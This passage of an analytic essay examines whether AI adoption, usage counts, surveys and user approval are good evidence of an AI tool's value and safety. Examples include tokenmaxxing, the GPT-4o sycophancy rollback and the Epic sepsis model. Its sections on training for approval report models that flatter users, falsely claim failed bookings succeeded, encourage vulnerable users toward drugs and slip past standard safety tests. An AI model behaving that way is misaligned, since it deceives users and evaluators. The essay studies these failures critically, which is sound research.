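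Looking at diagnoses that don't affect payment would also help. A tool that simply made records more complete should add these about as readily as the ones that bring in money. Adding only the profitable ones would suggest that the vendor designed the tool to find revenue, but this would be evidence about the vendor's aims more than about accuracy, because every added diagnosis could still be true.

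Even accurate coding doesn't imply that patients are better off. Oakes describes a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130 for the same treatment. Dai and colleagues think that fuller notes might help patients by leading doctors to treat chronic illnesses earlier. To find out, researchers would have to compare the treatment and health of patients whose doctors have scribes with those of similar patients whose doctors don't.

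## Surveys and usage counts under workplace pressure

Employers can give their staff a reason to use software that doesn't help with their work, just as billing rules can give a hospital a reason to buy software that doesn't help its patients. In 2026 several large technology companies expected their employees to use AI and let them see how much their colleagues used it. Some employees responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible whether or not the results are good.

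### Leaderboards at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

A Meta employee built the best-known ranking, a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", as a personal project. Munis reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (2026) that it tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days it recorded over 60 trillion tokens, or about 14 trillion a week, nearly twice what all of OpenRouter's customers used in a week of January. The top user's 281 billion tokens were about 400 times the average and could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

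The leaderboard went down two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Munis that the employee took it down voluntarily, without being asked by the company, but Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says Meta abolished it after a public backlash. Unnamed Meta engineers told Gergely that many colleagues ran agents that used tokens for little or no result, and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. Meta has not confirmed either of the engineers' claims.

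The account of Microsoft's ranking also comes from Gergely. The ranking began in January to encourage people to experiment, and some of the most senior engineers, who had previously written little code, reached the top five. One unnamed engineer admitted to inflating their count to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation, had it prototype features they never meant to build, and used an agent when they knew they could do the job faster by hand. An engineer at Salesforce described a widget that showed the minimum each person should spend on AI tools. Many developers there looked up what their colleagues spent and aimed slightly higher, so their spending is better evidence of their colleagues' spending than of the tools' value.

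In May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers watched the counts anyway (Roytburg, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, 2026). By early June, Amazon had closed its internal AI leaderboard, KiroRank. Amazon said that employees had built the leaderboard as an unofficial beta project, that it had achieved its goal of making people aware of AI, and that the company doesn't require teams to use AI (Tech Newsday, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, 2026). Employees who spoke anonymously to 404 Media suspected that Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. Some admitted to cheating, one after managers had complained that they weren't using AI enough.

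Remarks by Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice president, support the employees' version. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that he told staff that people had inflated their use and raised Amazon's costs, and added, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." But these remarks and a reported target that 80% of developers should use AI every week both reached the Financial Times through insiders, so neither is an official statement. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a similar warning that Amazon put into its guidance for engineers in October. Amazon apparently still counts AI use, judging by the title of Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

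Different reporters heard similar accounts from employees of several companies, so some people almost certainly did pad their counts. Nobody has published an estimate of how many, but even a few could distort a total. If one employee in a hundred used 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, purely for show, that employee would account for about half of all the tokens. AI companies record this waste as sales, so it also affects the market data. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*, reports that the trend raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

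### Why employers push people to use AI

Employers argue that people have to experiment with a new tool to learn what it is good for, and that most won't do so unprompted. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they work and that most will not try something new without an incentive. For example, if a tool takes ten hours to learn and then saves an hour a week, the worker recovers that time in ten weeks. But a worker who expects the tool to save nothing won't spend the ten hours and so won't find out that it helps. A temporary push could leave both the worker and the employer better off.

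Shopify's experience gives this argument some support. In 2025 the company celebrated its heaviest AI users on a leaderboard, which Gergely thinks helped developers get started. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the top spenders about what they were building, so padding their usage would have been embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

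Some executives go further and treat heavy use as a sign of good work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, though his company sells the chips that process them. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". This is one case, and an engineer who was already outstanding might have found more to do with AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* compares judging employees by token use to judging truck drivers by how much fuel they burn.

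### Goodhart's law in a ten-hour week

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A simple model shows how this can happen to token counts.

Suppose that a web developer and a firmware engineer each have ten hours a week in which they could use AI. It helps the web developer in eight of those hours and the firmware engineer in two. An hour of useful work with AI takes a million tokens. An hour of padding takes 20 million, because agents can work through pointless tasks without a break. Someone who spends u hours on useful AI work and c hours on padding has a count, in millions of tokens, of

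count = u + 20c.

Workers don't inflate their AI usage counts if nobody rewards high counts. In that case, the web developer's count is 8 and the firmware engineer's is 2, which correctly shows that the web developer gets more out of AI.

Now suppose every million tokens is worth b dollars to the worker, in praise or job security. An hour of ordinary work is worth $50 to them, an hour of useful AI work is worth $100 + b, and an hour of padding is worth 20b.

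| Reward per million tokens | An hour of padding is worth | Web developer's count | Firmware engineer's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 8 | 2 |
| $2 | $40 | 8 | 2 |
| $3 | $60 | 48 | 162 |
| $6 | $120 | 200 | 200 |

A $2 reward does no harm, because even ordinary work is worth more than padding. At $3, padding is worth more than ordinary work but less than useful AI work, so both pad in the hours when AI doesn't help. The firmware engineer has more of those hours, gives up eight hours of real work to padding, and comes out far ahead on the leaderboard. At $6 both do nothing but pad, so their counts no longer reflect how useful AI is to them.

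The reward also does little to encourage experiments. At $3, an hour spent trying AI on an unfamiliar task earns $3, while an hour of padding earns $60. An employer who wants people to experiment would do better to give them paid time to learn. A single trivial prompt is enough to meet a weekly use target, so the target causes less waste, but meeting it is almost no evidence that the tool is useful. Amazon now reportedly tracks "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This should be harder to pad, although a developer could still split one useful change into several.

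Employees can feel pressure to use AI even without an official reward. The Microsoft engineer was worried about job security, and some Amazon employees didn't believe the company's assurance about reviews. An evaluator therefore can't assume that use was voluntary just because it was optional under company policy.

### What developers say about use and trust

Surveys avoid some of this pressure if no manager sees the answers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), about 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output and 46% distrusted it.

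Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, though fewer than half answered the question about trust. The training company Ardan Labs reports in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) that 83% used at least one AI tool at work. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 48% trusted it when they could easily verify the output. Stack Overflow puts the total who expressed some degree of trust at 87% and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in the question. A developer who checked everything might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025, but could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 and be counted as trusting.

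Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the question about use also changed. The rise from 79% to 83% may therefore not be real. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds most of them through its own website, blog and mailing list. Developers who now ask an AI model their questions are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may miss some of the keenest users.

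High use with limited trust could reflect workplace pressure or sensible behaviour. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers seem to use AI mostly where they can catch its mistakes. Their use is therefore good evidence that AI helps with work they can check, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

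Comparing developers with students gives a rough idea of how much workplace pressure affects AI use. In an April 2026 Stack Overflow survey, reposted by traeai, 40% of developers used AI agents daily, as did 38% of students, who have no employer tracking their token use. The figure was 50% for senior executives and 28% for academic researchers. Students differ from developers in many other ways, but the small gap suggests that quotas are not the main reason developers use agents.

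### How much value do users think they get?

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value respondents produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

METR expected this difference because people take on new tasks when AI makes them cheap. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed-up for the whole week is then at least

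0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

But the academic would not have built the website without AI, and the website may add little to their research. So a developer may accurately report a large speed-up and still get only a modest benefit.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

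The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and partly because most of the value goes to employers. An employee whose output doubles while their pay stays the same has little financial reason to give up salary, so the answer may reflect comfort or fear of falling behind colleagues. METR suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' access for a month to make the question less hypothetical.

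### Use against the rules

Some employees use AI even though their employer forbids it. This is a very different signal from meeting a quota. The formula for hospital purchases applies here too, with the expected penalty in place of the price. If B is what the tool is worth to the employee for its own sake, R the reward for being seen to use it, p the chance of getting caught breaking a rule, and F the penalty, then use shows only that

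B > pF − R.

Suppose no rule forbids an AI tool, and meeting a quota for using it spares an employee a bad review, which is worth $200 a month to them. Their use shows only that the tool itself is worth more than −$200 a month to them, so it may be worse than useless. Suppose another employee uses a forbidden tool and gets no credit for it. Each month they have a 5% chance of getting caught and facing a penalty they would pay $4,000 to avoid, an expected loss of $200. The tool itself must therefore be worth more than $200 a month to them. If the employer also provides an approved tool for free, the forbidden one must be worth at least $200 a month more to them than the approved one.

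Workplace bans are common enough that AI use despite them matters as evidence. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's IT or security rules did not allow them to use AI agents. But evaluators will rarely see use that breaks such rules, because it doesn't appear on the company's dashboards and employees have good reason to hide it. Those who admit to it may be unusually relaxed about risk, or may underestimate their chance of getting caught.

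When employees use an AI system that their employer forbids, this is evidence that they find it useful, but very little evidence that it is safe. An associate who pastes a client's contract into a forbidden chatbot probably saves time. But the firm may have banned the chatbot because it could leak client documents, a risk that the associate can't check and that would mostly harm the client. The ban is better evidence about that risk than the associate's enthusiasm, if somebody at the firm actually examined the chatbot.

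### Measures that resist pressure better

An evaluator could start with unprompted use, such as use by teams that have no targets or dashboards, or use on people's own projects at home. Within a company that counts tokens, the share of employees who use a tool in a typical week is a more robust measure than the total token count, since a few people with idle agents can't raise it much. People who send one prompt a week to meet a target can still inflate it.

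Use after a mandate ends is better evidence, because people are no longer rewarded for it. In the model, removing the $3 reward would bring the two counts back down, from 48 to 8 and from 162 to 2, and each drop would measure how much of the count was padding. Use after the mandate would also test the employers' argument that the push teaches people something useful. If it does, more people should be using AI afterwards than before the push began, although some may continue out of habit.

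The leaderboards that closed in 2026 might have provided such a test, but many companies were cutting costs around the same time. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped their employees' use of AI, so a fall in token use could have come from the caps. Caps would have less effect on the share of people who still use the tool every week, since they seldom stop anyone from using it entirely.

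Spending from one's own budget can be the most informative measure, depending on what else the money could buy. Uber caps AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). If an allowance like that can be spent only on tokens, the employee gives up nothing by using it. The same is true of Huang's idea of giving engineers tokens worth about half their salary on top of their pay. If a team could instead spend the money on equipment, training or another vendor's tool, buying tokens would mean choosing to buy less of those things. The team's leader would be better placed to make that choice than an individual engineer, because the leader answers for the whole team's output and so has more reason to care about value to the employer.

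## User approval and return visits as training targets

Just as some employees pad their token counts to meet an employer's target, AI models change when developers train them to win users' approval. Approval may be a fair measure of quality before developers train on it, but training favours whatever raises approval, whether or not the answers get better. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Search engines had a similar problem more than a decade before chatbots.

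### Worse results, more searches

Microsoft evaluates changes to its search engine, Bing, with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current version or a new one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a fault gave one group very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked better beside bad results. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the worse results would have counted as an improvement if judged by the test's numbers alone.

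To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches in a month into three factors:

searches = users × (sessions per user) × (searches per session).

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare two versions, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Searches per session should fall when results improve, as long as people are finding answers and not giving up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. This measure became a key part of how Bing judges experiments.

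For example, suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two searches per session, or 20,000 searches in all. A fault raises searches per session to 2.2, and the total rises to 22,000. If people then lose patience and come back only eight times a month, the total falls to 17,600. A test that ends before then will record only the rise.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, enrolled 2.2 million users of a large search engine in a 47-day experiment and gave half of them an older, worse ranking of results. Searches per session rose on the first day. Sessions per user is the better measure, but it also rose for the first three days, and its later fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

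Retention would have been a poor measure here. Song and colleagues found no sign that more people abandoned the search engine when its results got worse. People who got especially bad results came back less often and brought easier tasks. The share of their searches made only to find a known website, such as Facebook, rose by about a quarter. An evaluator who counted them as retained customers would have missed that they no longer trusted the search engine with harder questions. Similarly, a lawyer who renews a research tool but now uses it only to look up court addresses would still count as a retained customer.

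### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

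A simple calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

reward = primary score + w × approval score,

where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users, and a flattering one gets 6 and 9. With w = 0.2 the candid answer wins by 9.0 to 7.8. With w = 0.8 the flattering one wins by 13.2 to 12.0. The preferred answer changes at w = 0.5, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

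Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' impressions and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

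OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would block future launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Ordinary users also objected loudly once the model was in general use, and OpenAI was watching their feedback when it decided to withdraw it, so the episode doesn't show that only experts can judge a model. Thumbs-up ratings and complaints measured different things. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer, often about themselves, and may not notice that the model praises everyone. The expert testers saw many answers and compared them with a written standard of how the model should behave. This wider view may have helped them as much as their expertise did.

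This is also only one case, and judging how much weight such hunches deserve would require knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Still, a few experienced people noticed something that the A/B tests had missed. Adding more users to the tests would probably not have helped, because the tests weren't measuring it.

### Would return visits have caught it?

Return visits may have been part of the problem at OpenAI, although Bing's experience suggests using them in place of approval. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one candidate for the April update did best in A/B tests because its users came back more often. Managers reportedly overruled the team responsible for the model's tone, which had warned that the candidate was too sycophantic.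 OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Users' warm approval of ChatGPT was an early warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

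OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. The company still tracks how regularly people come back, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. That inference is reasonable for a search engine, whose users mostly want to find something and leave, but weaker for a chatbot, because people can also come back to hear that they are right.

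### What Meta's users rewarded

OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave to approval, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot to train a model to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to win hearts, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

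Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the reward's weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A friendly goodbye had been a fairly harmless sign that a conversation had gone well, but this training made it a way to get hearts.

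The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The score comes from a model of paid annotators' preferences, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators don't always want what users want. Some of the 16% fall could therefore reflect disagreement between annotators and users. But hearts are a narrow sample of users' opinions, because only about one message in 1,000 gets one and they cluster in emotional conversations and personal writing. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

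Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. If the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. People who already like the chatbot may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

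### People trust the model that flatters them

The GPT-4o episode left open whether flattery does much harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first gave 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the posts, taken from a Reddit forum, readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

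Researchers then measured the effect of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model over eight rounds of chat.

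| Effect of the flattering answers | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Willingness to repair included apologising and changing one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label significantly changed these effects.

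Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". The model that left people less willing to make peace therefore scored higher on approval, trust and intent to return. Much of the harm falls on the other party to the quarrel, who never rates the answer, so even a perfect record of users' satisfaction would leave it out.

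Participants said they would return, but Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether they did. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the attraction of flattery from dislike of criticism. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, which would make the flattering answers less harmful. This might also partly explain why the effects were smaller there than in the imagined quarrels, where outside readers had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

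### Training on a few vulnerable users

Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions to models but didn't train a model on those reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

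In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Simulated users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and training produced a model that falsely told them the booking had gone through. In another, users discussed temptations such as taking drugs. When only 2% of them were gullible and rewarded encouragement, the trained model encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice. Among 1,000 such users, 980 would give good ratings for sensible advice and 20 would give them for dangerous encouragement. The average rating would look excellent, and someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

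Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the model that targeted the 2%. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the model then tried to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

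The results show that this can happen without anyone intending it, but not how often commercial models do it, because no real person took part and the researchers designed the settings to make such problems likely. The argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward bad answers, which seems a safe assumption given Cheng and colleagues' results.

### What people say they want and what they reward

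Developers could try to avoid these problems by asking people what they value and training for that. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value with how they score answers, using a public dataset from late 2023. In the dataset, 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and safety, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Helpfulness and factual accuracy got the highest importance ratings, at about 90 and 89 out of 100, and safety got 81.

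Length was the strongest predictor of a high score among answers to the same question, although the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. A similar increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points, while cautions and caveats made almost no difference. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. A developer who trained on these scores could raise them by making answers longer without making them more accurate.

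People's stated priorities may still have been sincere. Chen and colleagues used rough stand-ins for most qualities. For factual content, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words, which doesn't measure whether a claim is true. People who gave a quality high priority didn't reward its stand-in more, on average, but they did prefer models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that quality. They may well have been rewarding accuracy as they perceived it, and a longer answer can seem more accurate than it is.

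Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. So a law firm could learn more from an associate's request for a one-page memo than from a survey in which everyone says they value concision.

Votes on human writing also depend on more than sound reasoning. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Answers with emotional appeal or memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. Readers of such sites may be looking for entertainment, so this is weak evidence about people at work.

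### Do professionals reward the same things?

Most of these findings come from people who had little to lose by preferring a pleasant answer. An associate who asks an AI system to review a legal brief has more at stake. A flattering review is pleasant to read, but a judge may reject the argument eight months later.

How much this helps depends on whether people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Suppose a critical tool catches a serious flaw in one brief in 20 that a flattering tool would miss, and the flaw costs the associate $10,000 if anyone traces it to them. The critical tool is worth 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 per brief if such flaws are always traced, but only $25 if one in 20 is. An associate who would pay $40 to avoid the extra work and hurt pride will choose the critical tool in the first case and the flattering one in the second. In practice the associate won't know these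 numbers, and is likely to underestimate the critical tool's benefit if they have only used the flattering one.

Professional approval should therefore be most reliable when errors surface quickly. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code will find out when the program crashes, but a manager who asks whether a reorganisation plan is sound may never learn what a franker adviser would have said. Flattery may even affect professionals more than other users. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and vendors of professional tools have an incentive to present them that way.

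OpenAI's expert testers provide some direct evidence in favour of professionals, since they noticed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' ratings. But their job was to assess the model, whereas a lawyer or doctor assesses a tool while trying to finish other work. On the other side, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead outside annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Being assigned to judge the answers evidently didn't protect the annotators enough. However, annotators don't answer to a client for their mistakes, so the result doesn't settle how accountable professionals would do.

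A group of clinicians in Nairobi who were responsible for their patients unanimously said that an AI tool improved the care they gave. A later trial confirmed that their decisions were better but left the benefit to patients uncertain. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Both cases show that accountable people can be wrong about how much a tool helps, or at least more certain than the evidence allows. Neither case tested whether accountable people prefer a tool that flatters them.

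An experiment could test whether accountability protects professionals against flattery. Researchers could give lawyers two AI reviewers for their own drafts, one candid and one flattering, and plant the same number of errors in each set of drafts. Before the lawyers chose which reviewer to keep, the researchers would tell half of them that a senior partner was going to grade the finished work and discuss the errors with them. If accountability helps, these lawyers should choose the candid reviewer more often than the others do. If both groups preferred the flattering one, a developer would have little reason to expect better training data from professionals' approval than from anyone else's.

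## Safety harms that adopters do not see

Professionals can learn from a mistake only if they hear about it. They easily notice that a tool is useful, because one that saves ten minutes per contract does so several times a day. A safety failure may happen once in thousands of uses, come to light years later, go unreported, or hurt someone the adopter never meets. Adoption should therefore be weaker evidence of safety than of usefulness.

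### What 500 clean uses rule out

Suppose the law firm has used its drafting tool on 500 contracts and knows of no serious harm. Let p be the chance that any one contract causes serious harm. If the contracts are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

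Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a tool has drafted 500 contracts with no serious harms, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious harm at about 3/500, or 0.6%. The true rate may well be zero, but the record can't rule out two or three serious harms a year at a firm that uses the tool to draft 400 contracts annually.

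The rule assumes that the firm would notice every harm. If it notices only a share d, the chance of a *noticed* harm per contract is d × p, and the clean record limits only that product:

p ≈ 3/(d × n).

If the firm notices one harm in ten, the bound rises from 0.6% to 6%, and the firm would need 5,000 clean contracts to bring it back to 0.6%. If the firm never notices any harms, as with a pure credence attribute, no number of clean contracts gives a bound.

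Delay weakens the record further. Suppose a bad indemnity clause takes at least a year to cause a dispute, and the firm drafted only 100 of the 500 contracts more than a year ago. Only those 100 count, so the bound is 3% if the firm notices every harm and about 30% if it notices one in ten. Repetition has a similar effect. If the 500 contracts are copies of 50 templates, and the copies of each template are either all sound or all faulty, the firm has made only 50 observations.

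A clean record is also weak evidence that a tool is safe rather than dangerous. If one tool harms a client once in 10,000 contracts and another does so once in 1,000, the chance of 500 contracts without harm is 95% with the first and 61% with the second, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the firm notices only one harm in ten, the chance that it notices none in 500 contracts is 99.5% with the first tool and 95% with the second, and the ratio falls to 1.05. An evaluator who thought it 50% likely that the firm had the safer tool would then think it 51% likely.

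Even a harm the firm notices may not change its decision. Suppose the tool saves the firm $50 per contract, but one contract in 200 causes a loss of $20,000. The average loss is $100 per contract, twice the saving. If clients and other outsiders bear 90% of that loss, the firm loses only $10 per contract and has good reason to renew.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They tested the model on 38,455 hospital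 stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 7% of them.

The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

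Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

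The worst failures of such a model look like ordinary medicine, which is probably why so many hospitals could use it without noticing them. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, and a nurse or doctor recognises the sepsis without it, either in time or late. Nobody on the ward has a reason to blame the software. Staff do see the false alarms, but a hospital may tolerate those because it believes the system is catching the real cases.

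Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found that the new one performed better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

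That is a real improvement, but the model still needs close supervision. In 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients would have sepsis. The model would catch 25 of them, miss 16, and flag about 160 patients who didn't have it. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own past patients, so a hospital that skips this step can't assume the same results.

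Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their data leave out any case that both the model and the staff missed. They also didn't test whether the model saves lives.

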